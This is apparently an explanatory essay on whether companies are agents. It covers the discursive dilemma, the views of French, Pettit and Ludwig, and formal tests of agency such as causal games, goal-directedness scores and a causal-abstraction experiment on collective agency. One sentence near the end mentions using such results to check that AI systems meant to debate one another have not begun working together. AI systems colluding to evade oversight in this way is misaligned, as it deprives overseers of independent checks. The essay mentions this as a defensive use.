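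Majority voting also gives consistent judgments when the members can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. If their number is odd, the person in the middle is on the winning side of every vote, so the group ends up with her judgments. Alba, Bruno and Clara can't form such a row. With Alba in the middle, the votes on profit and on the law fit the pattern, but on the launch she is the only supporter, standing between two opponents. Discussion may bring a board closer to this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

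Pettit describes a less mechanical method, the *straw vote*. After each vote the members compare the result with their earlier decisions, and if they clash, the members negotiate over which judgment to give up. The method is flexible because no rule determines the choice. It also favors stubborn members, since a director who refuses to compromise may get her way on the question she cares about while the others make the concessions.

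### From a separate judgment to a separate mind

If the directors vote on the premises and the company launches the cereal, the company's judgment on the launch differs from the majority's. By the theorem, a group can't be consistent on every occasion if it settles each question simply by counting opinions on that question. In an earlier version of his paper on group minds, Pettit concluded that the way some collectives are minded is "starkly discontinuous" with the mentality of their members.

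The theorem alone is not enough to establish that conclusion. The launch decision is still a function of the directors' opinions about profit and the law, even though it is not a function of their opinions about the launch itself. Anyone who knows what each director thinks about profit and the law, and knows the procedure, can work out the result. Nobody would say that a spreadsheet had a view about the launch because it could do the same calculation.

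*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (Sylvan, 2012) calls the core argument in List and Pettit's later book *Group Agency* invalid. Sylvan argues that a group's belief in a proposition may depend directly on its members' attitudes to that same proposition, provided those attitudes are weaker than belief. Bruno doesn't think the company should launch the cereal, but he may be willing to let the launch stand as the company's position. If Alba and Clara are willing too, every director has an attitude that corresponds to the company's judgment. *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (Flanagan, 2017) also rejects the argument and traces it to an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine what a group intends.

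Pettit has a better argument against Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a group run by majority vote has no mind of its own and merely borrows one from a mechanical procedure. Pettit replies that such procedures will eventually produce contradictions, which the members have to notice and decide how to repair. In doing so, they form the group's mind themselves instead of borrowing it from the procedure.

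Pettit goes too far when he says that members cannot rely on any mechanical rule. Voting on premises is mechanical, and he and List say in their own paper that it gives consistent results when the premises are logically independent of one another. His claim is more plausible for a group that makes judgments over several years, because no list of premises drawn up at the start will cover every question that arises later, and someone has to decide what to do when new facts conflict with earlier commitments.

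What happens after the vote would be better evidence of a group agent. Suppose the directors vote first on the launch and then on profit, and this commits the company to the recorded judgment that the health claim is unlawful, although two of the three directors think it lawful. If the marketing department then removes similar claims from other packets, and the board changes its position when a court rules that such claims are legal, the recorded judgment functions as a belief. It predicts the company's conduct better than a poll of the three directors would. If the staff instead ignore the record and follow what they know most of the directors think, the recorded judgment does not function as a belief.

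*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* applies a similar test to the US Supreme Court. The Court sometimes states premises that only a minority of the justices support. The test compares the influence of these premises on later cases with the influence of reasoning that a majority supported. Equal influence would suggest that the Court has a mind of its own, while greater influence for the majority's reasoning would suggest that the Court's judgments reduce to those of its members.

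Tactical voting weakens this kind of evidence. If Bruno lied about profits, the company's gloomy forecast will puzzle someone who treats the company as an agent weighing evidence, but not someone who knows Bruno. Moen infers that treating groups as agents predicts their behaviour reliably only in ideal circumstances. How much this matters for companies depends on how often directors vote tactically, which is an empirical question. A company that passes the test might still be nothing more than its people and their arrangements, but passing gives an analyst who wants to predict its behaviour a reason to list it.

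### Three of the test companies

The shell company only seems to meet all three conditions. It signs leases, but it is the owner who knows what the apartment building is worth and wants income from it. On paper the company has delegated its decisions to its only director, who signs whatever the owner's lawyer sends. The theorem doesn't apply, because it needs at least two people and here there are no differing judgments to combine. Pettit holds that an organisation with a single dictatorial spokesperson acts out that person's mind and not one of its own. The rents would stay the same if another firm supplied a new director, but not if the owner changed her mind.

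In the founder-controlled company, seven directors vote, but they in effect delegate to the founder any question that matters to her, because a director who defies her can lose his seat. If the board faced the directors' dilemma about a new scanner, she would settle it. The board's judgments about lobbying are also hers.

The founder can't form every judgment for 4,000 employees, however. Whether a scanner is safe to ship may depend on engineers' test reports, a safety committee's vote and promises the company made to regulators years ago. The result could be a judgment she has never considered and few of the engineers would have reached alone. If the staff keep to it and revise it when new tests come in, then on safety the company meets List's conditions in a way that it doesn't on lobbying. The founder could still overrule the committee, but unless she does, the committee's procedure produces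 the judgment.

The widely held company is the strongest candidate of the three, since nobody in it can impose a complete set of judgments on the rest. Its buying policy survived two changes of chief executive, which suggests that the policy belonged to neither of them, but this is weak evidence because habit or a long contract could have the same effect. The conditions also require the policy to serve a goal and respond to information. If buyers report a failed harvest and the company switches suppliers, whoever is chief executive, it is behaving as an agent. If the directors vote on each large order separately, record no reasons and contradict their earlier decisions, it is much closer to a crowd. The share register would look the same in both cases, so an analyst would need the board's minutes and the purchasing records to tell them apart.

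## Whether a company is an agent or only a way of speaking about people

Even if the widely held food company keeps to its recorded judgments and revises them when the facts change, an individualist can still say that "the company wants cheap wheat" is shorthand for a claim about 60,000 people, just as an astronomer can talk about sunrise without thinking that the sun moves. Much of the modern dispute goes back to "The Corporation as a Moral Person", a 1979 article by the American philosopher Peter French.

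### French's argument from the organisation chart

French wanted to show that companies can be morally responsible, and he thought this required them to act intentionally. He took his account of intentional action from the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this account, if a woman flips a switch, lights a room and alerts a burglar, she has done one thing that fits three descriptions. She lit the room intentionally but alerted the burglar unintentionally. For Davidson, someone is the agent of an event if at least one true description of it presents it as something she did intentionally.

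French's argument for companies can be set out in four steps:

1. A company has an *internal decision structure*. This consists of an organisation chart, which shows who holds which post and who reports to whom, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's. Some rules concern procedure, such as a majority vote of the board. Others require the decision to fit the company's policy.
2. When people in those posts follow the rules, "the company did it" is a true description of what they did.
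3. If the act carries out the company's policy, the company did it for reasons of its own, whatever private reasons the people had.
4. Anything that acts for reasons of its own acts intentionally, so companies act intentionally.

In French's example, three executives of an oil company decide whether it will join a uranium cartel. One might vote to join to earn a bonus, another to please the chairman, and the third because the staff's reports convinced him. The company's reason differs from all three. It joins because the cartel serves its policy, such as increasing profits.

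The second step is the most secure. People routinely use rules to redescribe acts. For example, a raised hand at an auction counts as a bid, and the attribution rules of company law work in much the same way.

The first step is harder to apply than it looks because official charts often don't show how a company really decides. Suppose the food company's written policy forbids price-fixing, but its regional sales managers fix prices every month and their superiors reward them for it. By the official rules, the company has never fixed a price. French could redraw the chart to match the practice, but then he would need something other than the chart to tell a hidden policy from plain disobedience.

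The third step is the weakest. Some people set a policy and other people follow it. A babysitter who puts the children to bed at eight because their parents left a note is acting on the parents' reasons, and nobody would say the note had reasons of its own. The shell company also has an internal decision structure. Its chart has one post, its director's signature counts as its decision, and its policy is to earn rent. It would be an agent under French's argument, even though all of its reasons are its owner's.

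An internal decision structure determines which acts count as the company's, but not whether the reasons behind them are the company's own. To show that they are, French would need to point to a policy that no single person dictates and that the staff keep correcting as they learn more.

### The company as a nexus of contracts

Three years before French's article, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling took the opposite view in "Theory of the Firm", a paper mainly about the costs that arise when managers' interests differ from owners'. They called the firm a legal fiction that serves as a *nexus*, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals such as workers, lenders, suppliers and investors. They argued that a firm's behaviour is like a market's because it results from many people pursuing their own ends. They thought asking whether a firm has social responsibilities was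 as misleading as treating the wheat market as a person with intentions, which hardly anyone does.

Pettit objects to this comparison with markets. Companies and markets both consist of contracts, but it doesn't follow that companies, like markets, are not agents. Animals and trees both consist of cells, yet only animals are agents. Whether something is an agent depends on how its parts are arranged, and a company has a decision-making structure that a market lacks.

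This defeats Jensen and Meckling's inference, but they could give it up and keep the comparison. Pettit says that a company's structure lets an observer predict how its judgments would change with new evidence. The wheat market is predictable in this way too, since the price usually rises after news of a drought. A company and a market differ more clearly in how they respond to obstacles. If one of the food company's mills burns down, its staff will look for another way to fill the orders, and if that fails they will try a third. Nobody in the wheat market has the job of returning the price to a particular level after it moves.

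The contract theory also describes the law incompletely because, as Hansmann and Kraakman argued, contracts alone could hardly create entity shielding. The theory fits the shell company best, because there is almost nothing to describe beyond its director's contract with another firm and its tenants' leases.

### Restating company talk as talk about people

A more careful individualist can accept that companies are organised and still deny that they have minds. Ludwig (2017), in *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, begins with the main reason to think they do, which is that a company's aims stay much the same as its staff change, so the aims seem to belong to the company and not to its current staff. Ludwig gives a *deflationary* account, which keeps ordinary talk about what companies want and believe but does not take it to describe a separate mind.

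The account relies on what philosophers call *status functions*, which something can perform only because people accept that it has them. People can buy lunch with a banknote, for example, because they accept it as money. Ludwig's *status role* is a status function that a person performs partly through her own intentional acts. The food company's chief buyer has such a role, which she performs by deciding what to order.

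With roles defined in this way, an individualist can translate sentences about companies into sentences about people. "The food company decided in March to buy Canadian wheat" becomes "In March, the people whose posts gave them authority over buying decided in that role to buy Canadian wheat, and their colleagues treated the question as settled." A sentence about a policy that has lasted ten years becomes a longer one about successive holders of the same posts, each of whom accepted the policy on arrival.

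Elsewhere Ludwig argues that groups perform no *primitive* actions. A primitive action, such as moving a finger, is one that somebody performs without doing something else in order to perform it. A company can sign a lease only if somebody moves a pen. Ludwig concludes that, strictly speaking, only individuals act. David Rönnegard, another critic of French, argues that acting intentionally requires the mental state of intending, which a company can't have. On his view, when the chief buyer carries out company policy, the intention is hers.

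The translations seem to work, and Pettit can accept them, since he says that companies operate through "psychological adjustments among their members". He and Ludwig disagree about whether a company that acts only through people can be an agent. Ludwig can infer that it is not one only if he assumes that an agent must perform some actions without relying on other agents. List's definition does not require this, and it leaves open what an agent's beliefs and goals are made of.

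So Ludwig and List could agree about everything that anyone in the food company did or thought in March and still disagree about whether the company is an agent. Each could accuse the other of choosing a definition to suit his conclusion. For a study of power, List's definition is more useful because it picks out the things that will pursue an outcome by different means. Rönnegard's might suit a study of guilt better.

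The translations also rely on information about how the company is organised, so an analyst who translates a sentence about the company into one about people still has to study its organisation. The longer sentence about Canadian wheat mentions posts, authority over buying and a decision that colleagues treat as settled, without naming anyone, and she can learn about these only through such study.

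### Three ways of being a fiction

In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) distinguishes three versions of the claim that group agents are fictions and rejects them all.

On the *expressive* version, crediting a group with agency is a metaphor, as when a journalist writes that the bond market is nervous. Pettit has a good answer to this in his account of how companies speak for themselves. He distinguishes reporting an attitude from *avowing* it. Someone who reports an attitude describes it from the evidence, as she would describe another person's, and she may get it wrong. Someone who avows an intention makes up her mind in the act of speaking. If she doesn't follow through, she can say that she changed her mind, but she can't plausibly say that she misread it. If she made a promise, she can't use changing her mind as an excuse either.

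Suppose the food company's purchasing director tells farmers in April that the company intends to buy 200,000 tonnes of wheat after the harvest, and in September it buys none. The company may say that demand collapsed and it changed its plans. But it can't say that the director misjudged what it intended, any more than the borrower in Pettit's loan example could, because she was committing the company, not reporting a survey of her colleagues. By contrast, a journalist who calls the bond market nervous commits nobody to anything and may simply be wrong.

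This shows that talk of a company's intentions is often literal enough for farmers to plan their planting around it, but not whose intentions they are. The shell company's director also commits the company whenever he signs a lease, and a tenant can hold the company to it. A test based on commitment would therefore count both the shell company and the food company as agents.

The *pragmatic* version holds that the agency belongs to one or more individuals, and that people credit it to the group for convenience. Pettit replies with the discursive dilemma, in which a company's judgment can differ from the majority's. This reply works for some of the food company's decisions, but not for the shell company or the scanner company's lobbying, which each follow one woman's wishes. The pragmatic version is therefore true of only some companies, and it can even be true of the scanner company on lobbying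 but false of it on safety.

On the *theoretical* version, a theory of society can do without group agents because they explain nothing that individuals can't explain. Pettit replies that treating a company as an agent helps to predict what it will do. Moen disputes this, citing tactical voting. In *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), Moen returns to whether group agency is real and argues against List and Pettit's realism.

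Requiring group agents to be indispensable before counting them as real sets too high a standard. Someone with unlimited knowledge of a chess player's neurons might predict her next move without mentioning her plans, and nobody would infer that she has none. But the comparison favours Pettit too much, because directors, unlike neurons, can try to mislead one another or vote tactically. An observer who knows them personally can therefore sometimes predict a board's decision better than one who has read all its policies.

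Another puzzle is how a group agent could come into existence. Pettit thinks that people form one by agreeing to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that a collection of people would seem to need to be an agent already to make that agreement. Companies largely avoid the difficulty because no collective decision has to come first. A founder can register a company by herself, with rules for decisions already written into its constitution, and each recruit accepts those rules separately when she takes the job. The puzzle is more troublesome for a circle of friends that gradually turns into a club.

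### Agency, responsibility and consciousness

French and his critics often argue about three separate questions at once: whether companies are agents, whether anyone can properly blame them, and whether they have experiences. A cat is an agent and presumably conscious, but nobody holds it morally responsible for killing a bird. Pettit counts his bottle-righting robot as an agent, but few people would think it conscious or guilty.

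Pettit's first premise is that companies are *conversable* agents, meaning they can use words to commit themselves, as the food company did in April. His second is that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible. Someone could accept the first premise and reject the second. Pettit also calls companies "persons", but only in the sense that they can speak for themselves and make commitments, not that they have the moral status of human beings.

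Patricia Werhane, in *Persons, Rights and Corporations* (1985), imagined a company called Robotron that robots and computers run by themselves. It has everything in French's internal decision structure, so by his argument it acts intentionally. She thought it was still not a moral person, and that French had mistaken a necessary condition for a sufficient one. If she is right, her example counts against his conclusion that companies are moral persons, but not against his conclusion that they are agents.

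Public anger at companies doesn't settle the matter either. Axeman, in a doctoral dissertation on French's argument, considers several things people might mean when they blame a company. They may think it really is a moral person, they may want it to accept that it caused the harm and pay compensation, or they may be blaming the human beings who made the decision. Protesters with the same placard outside the food company's headquarters could mean any of these.

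Another objection to corporate responsibility is that companies are puppets and have no free will. *The free will of corporations* (2014) replies that some companies act from their own "actional springs", roughly the sources within an agent that move it to act. This is plausible for the food company if its buying policy actually guides successive managers, but the objection is plainly right about the shell company.

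Hardly anyone believes that the food company is conscious and feels something when a harvest fails. Philosophers disagree about whether this matters for blame. Some doubt that something with no experiences can be guilty in the full sense, while others think that being able to understand moral reasons and act on them is enough.

A study of power needs an answer only to the question about agency. The food company's orders move the price of wheat whether or not the company can be blamed or can feel anything. A drought moves the price too, but only the company will try to get round a tariff, by having its buyers look for another supplier. A government planning a tariff has to anticipate that response. The same applies to states, which Pettit (2023) also regards as group agents. Diplomats have to anticipate what a state will do, whether or not people agree that a state can be guilty.

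Treating power and responsibility as a single question leads to mistakes. Someone who believes that companies can't be guilty might leave them off a list of the powerful, and someone who finds that a company is powerful might blame it for a decision that a particular director made and could have refused to make. A prosecutor or campaigner deciding whom to pursue needs to know who is responsible as well as who is powerful.

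### If the individualist is right

Even if Ludwig is right that only human beings are agents, companies could still be real. Botting, in *Collectives as Theoretical Entities*, argues that groups and individuals are on the same footing as entities, and that a word for such an entity refers to something real if people can manipulate it. But he denies that a group can be an agent in its own right. On his view, if a government taxes Canadian wheat and a food company's orders move to Argentina as a result, the government has manipulated something real, even though the only agents involved were people.

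The company may also remain the best unit for prediction. Suppose the food company's policy is to hold ninety days' supply of wheat and to buy from the cheapest of three approved countries. An analyst who knows the policy, the current stock and the three prices can forecast next month's orders well without knowing any employee's name. A second analyst who interviews the company's buyers instead will mostly hear them describe the same policy. If a new chief executive arrives, the first analyst only has to check whether the policy has changed, while the second may have to start again.

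For predicting the founder-controlled company's lobbying, the founder is a better unit of analysis than the company. If she changes her mind about medical regulation, the company's lobbyists will have new instructions within days, and a forecast based on last year's spending will be wrong. Even the food company can become harder to predict from its policies during a takeover bid. Directors who expect to lose their seats may vote to protect them, and an analyst would do better to study the directors than the company's official strategy. Moen's warning about tactics applies most strongly in cases like this.

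An individualist also has to decide where to record the food company's power over the price of wheat. Dividing it equally among the 60,000 employees would credit each with a small influence that almost none of them has. Assigning it all to the chief buyer would exaggerate the buyer's power, since a buyer who ignored the policy for long would probably lose her job. The most accurate entry is "the people in the food company's posts, acting under its rules", which takes up one line on the list, as "the food company" would.

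## Formal tests for treating a group as one agent

An analyst who lists the food company as a single entry assumes that it will behave like a single thing with a single aim. Philosophers and computer scientists have turned this assumption into a test, which counts something as an agent if treating it as one successfully predicts what it does. Until recently, formal versions of the test covered only single agents, such as a mouse or a program. A 2026 version covers groups whose members have their own aims, and it is precise enough that a group can fail it.

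### Predicting by aims

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the *intentional stance* in *Intentional Systems* (1971). It means ignoring what a thing is made of and predicting its behaviour as that of a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone who wants to predict a chess computer's next move could trace the current through its circuits, but she will do better to assume that it wants to win and can see the board. Dennett held that beliefs are objective, but that only the success of such predictions can confirm that something has them.

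The method suits companies because it doesn't require a brain. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argued that corporations already meet the definition of an agent in Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence. The textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. A corporation keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most of it in the minds and skills of its staff. It draws conclusions through its business procedures, for example when the appropriate people check a proposal against the company's goals.

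The textbook definition is too easy to satisfy. A thermostat meets it by sensing the temperature and switching on a heater, and the shell company meets it by receiving letters from its tenants and sending them leases. Kuipers therefore adds that companies differ in how independent they are. He writes that a tiny company's agency is effectively the same as its creators', while a large company is distinct from even its most powerful member. His evidence is that Apple dismissed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if they had been the same agent.

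Jobs's dismissal proves that Apple was distinct from him, but not that it was an agent in addition to the people who dismissed him. Kuipers accepts that the episode could be described as politics among senior managers, but replies that companies make decisions through such politics, much as brains make them through competition between neurons. Both descriptions fit this single event equally well, so an observer would need cases where their predictions differ to choose between them.

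Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, uses a thermostat to ask when it is useful to explain behavior by aims. We can say that the thermostat closed its switch because it wanted the room to be at 65 degrees and believed the room was colder, but one simple mechanism already explains every movement of the switch. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sensations, and a physiologist might find nothing that those movements have in common except the food. A food company is more like the animal. Its staff respond to a drought by changing suppliers and to a fire by moving production, and these responses are alike in that they keep the flour arriving.

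### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. This excludes systems whose behaviour fits a goal only by accident. In the paper's example, a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Assuming that the rock wants to stop the water predicts its behaviour perfectly, but the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

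By this definition, an installed thermostat is not an agent. If an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching as before. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known this, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. The same applies to most trained programs, which stop adapting when their training ends.

To apply the definition, researchers draw the system as a *causal game*, a diagram in which squares stand for decisions, circles for events nobody chooses, and diamonds for what each player wants. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a square shows what the decision-maker knows when she decides. In a small diagram of the food company, an arrow would run from "where to buy wheat" to "whether it arrives on time", and another from there to "profit".

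A *mechanised* causal game adds a rule for every item in the diagram. The rule for delivery gives the chance of a delay from each country, and the rule for a decision is the decision-maker's policy. Further arrows show which rules depend on which. If the buyer changes her policy because a port strike makes Canadian deliveries less reliable, an arrow runs from the delivery rule to her policy. No such arrow runs to the rock's rule. Kenton and colleagues find agents by changing one rule at a time and looking for these arrows.

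That procedure gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced it with a score, which they illustrate with a mouse looking for cheese. The same sum works for a buyer who chooses between two countries each month, when either country is equally likely to be the cheaper. Suppose she picks the cheaper one 80 per cent of the time. A forecaster who thinks she buys at random gives each choice a probability of 0.5. Another, who thinks she wants low prices but makes mistakes, gives the cheaper country 0.8. The score is the second forecaster's average advantage, measured in logarithms of the probabilities:

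0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A buyer who always found the cheaper country would score ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. In a simulated grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score for perfect behaviour fell as the goal became easier to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of pursuing it. By the same reasoning, a company that makes a profit in a year when all its competitors do gives little evidence that it pursues profit.

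Other researchers have formalised Dennett's idea without comparing forecasts. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo ask whether a system's physical workings are consistent with the system having beliefs and acting on them as well as possible. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), McGregor, timorl and Virgo work out how to attribute goals and beliefs to systems that behave partly at random.

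### An agent relative to an aim and a standard

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond extended the causal approach to groups in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). They were worried that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has separately, but their definitions apply equally to a board of directors.

The definitions begin with a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A standard of rationality specifies which policies a rational agent with that utility function could adopt, given the rules that govern everything else. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use *best response*, which allows only the policies with the highest expected utility. Something is an agent relative to a utility function and a standard if, whatever the other rules are, it adopts a policy that the standard allows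 under those rules. The food company's buyer might therefore be an agent relative to low cost but not relative to high quality.

This creates a loophole. If the utility function gives every outcome the value 7, all policies are equally good, so whatever a rock does is a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a model avoids false predictions only because it makes no real predictions. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if changing the other rules can change how it behaves on the same information. The rock fails this test because it behaves the same way whatever happens to the pipe.

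The condition doesn't exclude every trivial case. A weathercock turns freely in a dry climate but sticks in a wet one, where its bearing rusts, so the same wind can produce different behaviour. If the utility function assigns 7 to every outcome, whatever the weathercock does is a best response, and it counts as a non-trivial agent. An analyst also has to choose a utility function under which some possible behaviour would not be a best response.

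### When one agent can stand in for many

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. Suppose an analyst has a detailed model of the food company, with all its buyers and directors, and a simple model in which the company is one agent. To apply the theory, she first decides which parts of the detailed model each part of the simple one stands for, without using any part twice. She then needs a way to translate both outcomes and changes in the rules, so that eleven directors' votes become one purchase order and a new bonus scheme for buyers becomes, say, a new aim for the company.

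An analyst can make a change in the detailed model and summarise what happens, or translate the change and make it in the simple model. The simple model is valid if both methods always give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and if the two models also agree when she changes nothing. In a *strong* abstraction, every possible change in the simple model also corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

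Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a common design for programs that learn from rewards. In an *actor-critic* program, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and aims to be accurate. The actor chooses an action and aims for a high prediction from the critic. The program as a whole plainly pursues reward, although neither part aims at it. This puzzled researchers, because a standard method for inferring incentives from such diagrams implied that neither part had any reason to influence the events that produce the reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a diagram with a single agent would also describe the program accurately, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved this for a one-step version.

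A company can have the same structure. Suppose a forecaster earns a bonus for accuracy, and a buyer has instructions to follow the forecast. Canadian wheat arrives on time with probability 0.9 and Argentine wheat with probability 0.6. The company has a 0.8 chance of a profitable month if the wheat is on time and 0.3 if it is late. The forecaster works out the chance of a profit for each country:

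Canada: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75
Argentina: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

The buyer orders from Canada. A port strike then cuts the order's chance of arriving on time to 0.4, the forecast for Canada falls to 0.50, and the buyer switches to Argentina. The forecaster cares only about being accurate and the buyer cares only about following her forecasts, but a single agent that wanted profit would have made the same choice both times. The one-agent model is valid because this would be true for any other set of probabilities.

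The proof assumes that the forecasts are accurate. If the forecaster's boss punished gloomy forecasts, the forecaster might keep Canada's figure at 0.75 during the strike, and the model of a profit-seeking company would then predict the wrong country.

People with exactly the same goal do not necessarily form a single agent, as an example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. In a company version of it, the managers of two mills each choose between old and new machinery, and the mills can share spare parts only if both managers choose the same. The result is worth 1 to both if both keep the old machines, 2 if both buy new ones, and nothing if they differ. When both have old machines, neither gains by switching alone, so they may keep them indefinitely. A single agent choosing for both would buy new machines, so the one-agent model is not valid. It becomes valid if each manager chooses assuming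 that the other will follow.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gets such cases wrong because it merges agents with a shared utility into one. In *Copperweld*, the US Supreme Court likewise relied partly on shared interests when it counted a parent company and its subsidiary as one actor. That may be sensible in antitrust law, but the two mills show that shared interests alone don't make two decision-makers behave as one.

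### An experiment with voting rules

Few real groups will satisfy the definition exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group comes to it. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. Every citizen benefits from her own country's pollution, *q*, up to a point, and suffers from the world total, *Q*. Her utility is

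*aq − bq² − dQ²*

where *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. The simple model has only five players, the countries, each with a utility function of the same form. If each country does the best it can given what the others do, its pollution is

*q = α/2 − δQ*

where *α* is its *a* divided by its *b*, and *δ* is its *d* divided by its *b*.

The researchers then lowered the citizens' *a* by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate each one into new values of *α* for the five countries, and tested it on 500 others. They measured collective agency by how much better the five-player model predicted pollution than a forecast that nothing would change. They tried three voting rules. Under the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the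 level with the highest total utility. Under *median voting*, the middle vote wins. Under *random dictator*, one randomly chosen citizen decides for her country.

| Voting rule | Error of the five-player model | Error if nothing changes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

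The result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves was certain in advance because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as a country's utility. The five-player model is therefore exactly valid, and the remaining error comes from the network. The result for median voting is more informative because the model did nearly as well even though no such proof was available.

Random dictator did badly because it chooses the deciding citizen by lot each time. If the same citizen always decided, the country's utility function would be hers, and the five-player model would again be exactly valid. The shell company would pass the test for the same reason, because one woman's aims explain everything it does. The test can show that a one-agent model works, but not whether the agent is the company or its owner.

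The high scores are also weaker evidence of collective agency than they look. The network's choice of *α* for each country could depend on the changes to all 1,000 citizens. Setting *α* = 2(*q* + *δQ*) makes the equation above true for any levels of pollution. So for any voting rule under which pollution depends on preferences in a regular way, some set of aims will fit, whether or not the countries behave like agents. The scores mainly distinguish between rules that a network can learn and rules that depend on luck.

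A stricter experiment would let a country's aims depend only on its own citizens' preferences, then check whether those aims predict how the country reacts to changes abroad. Jørgensen and colleagues did make changes confined to other countries, but used them to estimate *δ*. They present their experiment as a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions.

### When no group agent can arise

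Jørgensen and colleagues also proved a result in the other direction. A group is not a non-trivial agent if every component of its decision follows a rule that stays the same however the rules around it change, and if the simple model is a strong abstraction that keeps every distinction in the information the group acts on.

Imagine that three programs buy the food company's wheat. One reorders when stock falls below ninety days' supply, one picks the cheapest of three countries to buy from, and one pays the invoices. They react to stock levels and prices, but nothing revises their rules. If wheat from the cheapest country began to ruin the flour, the programs would keep buying it. Together, the three respond to the same information in the same way whatever changes elsewhere, so they fail the condition for a non-trivial agent.

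The requirement about information prevents the mistaken conclusion that a company has changed how it responds to events. Suppose its buyers follow fixed rules. They buy from Argentina after a drought in Canada but wait out a strike. If the simple model records both events only as "bad news" and strikes become more common, the company will seem to have changed how it responds to bad news, although no buyer has changed her rule.

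The result doesn't apply if any component revises its rule, and almost every company has staff who revise theirs. It is more useful for groups of programs. A set of shops whose pricing programs never change their rules would not by itself be a non-trivial agent, but the supplier who updates those programs might be. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using such results to check that AI systems meant to criticise one another in a debate have not begun to work together. They call their proposition a first example and would like a fuller theory.

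### Testing the food company

To run the test on the food company, an analyst has to state the company's aim, such as "the lowest cost of reliable flour", before she looks at the results. The choice matters because some aims would fit anything the company did. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if its goal can be its own actions. For example, the aim "to place exactly the orders it placed" would fit whatever the company ordered.

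She then looks at what happens when circumstances change. She can't impose a tariff or replace the chief executive, so she has to rely on events that happen anyway, and on purchasing records and board minutes from before and after them.

| What changes | What one agent would do | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| A tariff makes Canadian wheat dearer | Buy elsewhere if the total cost is lower | Orders stay in Canada although the buyers know of a cheaper source |
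| A new chief executive arrives, with costs unchanged | Carry on as before | Orders follow the new executive's preferences |
| The board takes the same questions in a different order | Reach the same decision | The decision changes |
| A costlier delivery to one mill would save more at another | Accept the extra cost | Each mill's manager protects his own budget |

The third row is a serious possibility for any board that votes, as the three directors' decision about the breakfast cereal showed. The fourth is a common complaint in large companies. The company may still have aims in either case, but the analyst needs to include the managers or the agenda in her model to predict what it will do.

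A change in the buyers' pay is harder to interpret. If the company starts paying them by the tonne and they order too much, the analyst can say that the company now wants more wheat, because the definition lets her treat a new bonus as a new aim. If she has to revise the aim after every surprise, the aims don't help her predict what the company will do. To guard against this, she can set some events aside, settle on an aim using the others, and then forecast the ones she set aside. Her forecasts should also beat a simple rule such as "the same orders as last year".

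A company may fail the test because it has a different aim or because the standard of rationality is too strict. Jørgensen and colleagues allow for looser standards, under which the analyst might accept any purchase within 5 per cent of the lowest cost. But the looser the standard, the less a pass shows, and if the margin were wide enough, a company that ordered almost at random would pass.

### Is prediction enough?

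One might object that these tests concern prediction rather than agency. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Stich observes that, for Dennett, any object counts as an intentional system if it is useful to predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational. Dennett decides this pragmatically, without asking whether the object really has beliefs. The tests that require a system to adapt are more demanding, since they exclude the rock, but they still depend only on the system's behaviour.

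MacDermott and colleagues concede part of the objection. Their score depends on which variables the researcher measures, so a system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to record. The score also describes behaviour only in the conditions observed, and two nearly identical policies can score very differently if one early choice leads them into different conditions. They think studying a system's internal workings might solve both problems, though for neural networks this research is at an early stage. Companies are much easier to study this way, because an analyst can read the minutes and interview the staff. She may find that the buyers chose low prices for ten years only because low prices happened to coincide with good quality, which purchasing records alone would not reveal.

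The wheat market is harder to classify. In a simple competitive market, the quantity traded maximises the combined gains of buyers and sellers, and it adjusts when costs change. A model with one agent that wants to maximise those gains would therefore predict the market well, and the agent would be non-trivial. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as a group that might count as a collective agent without shared objectives. Jensen and Meckling compared firms to markets to show that firms have no intentions, but under a purely behavioural test the comparison could equally show that markets have intentions.

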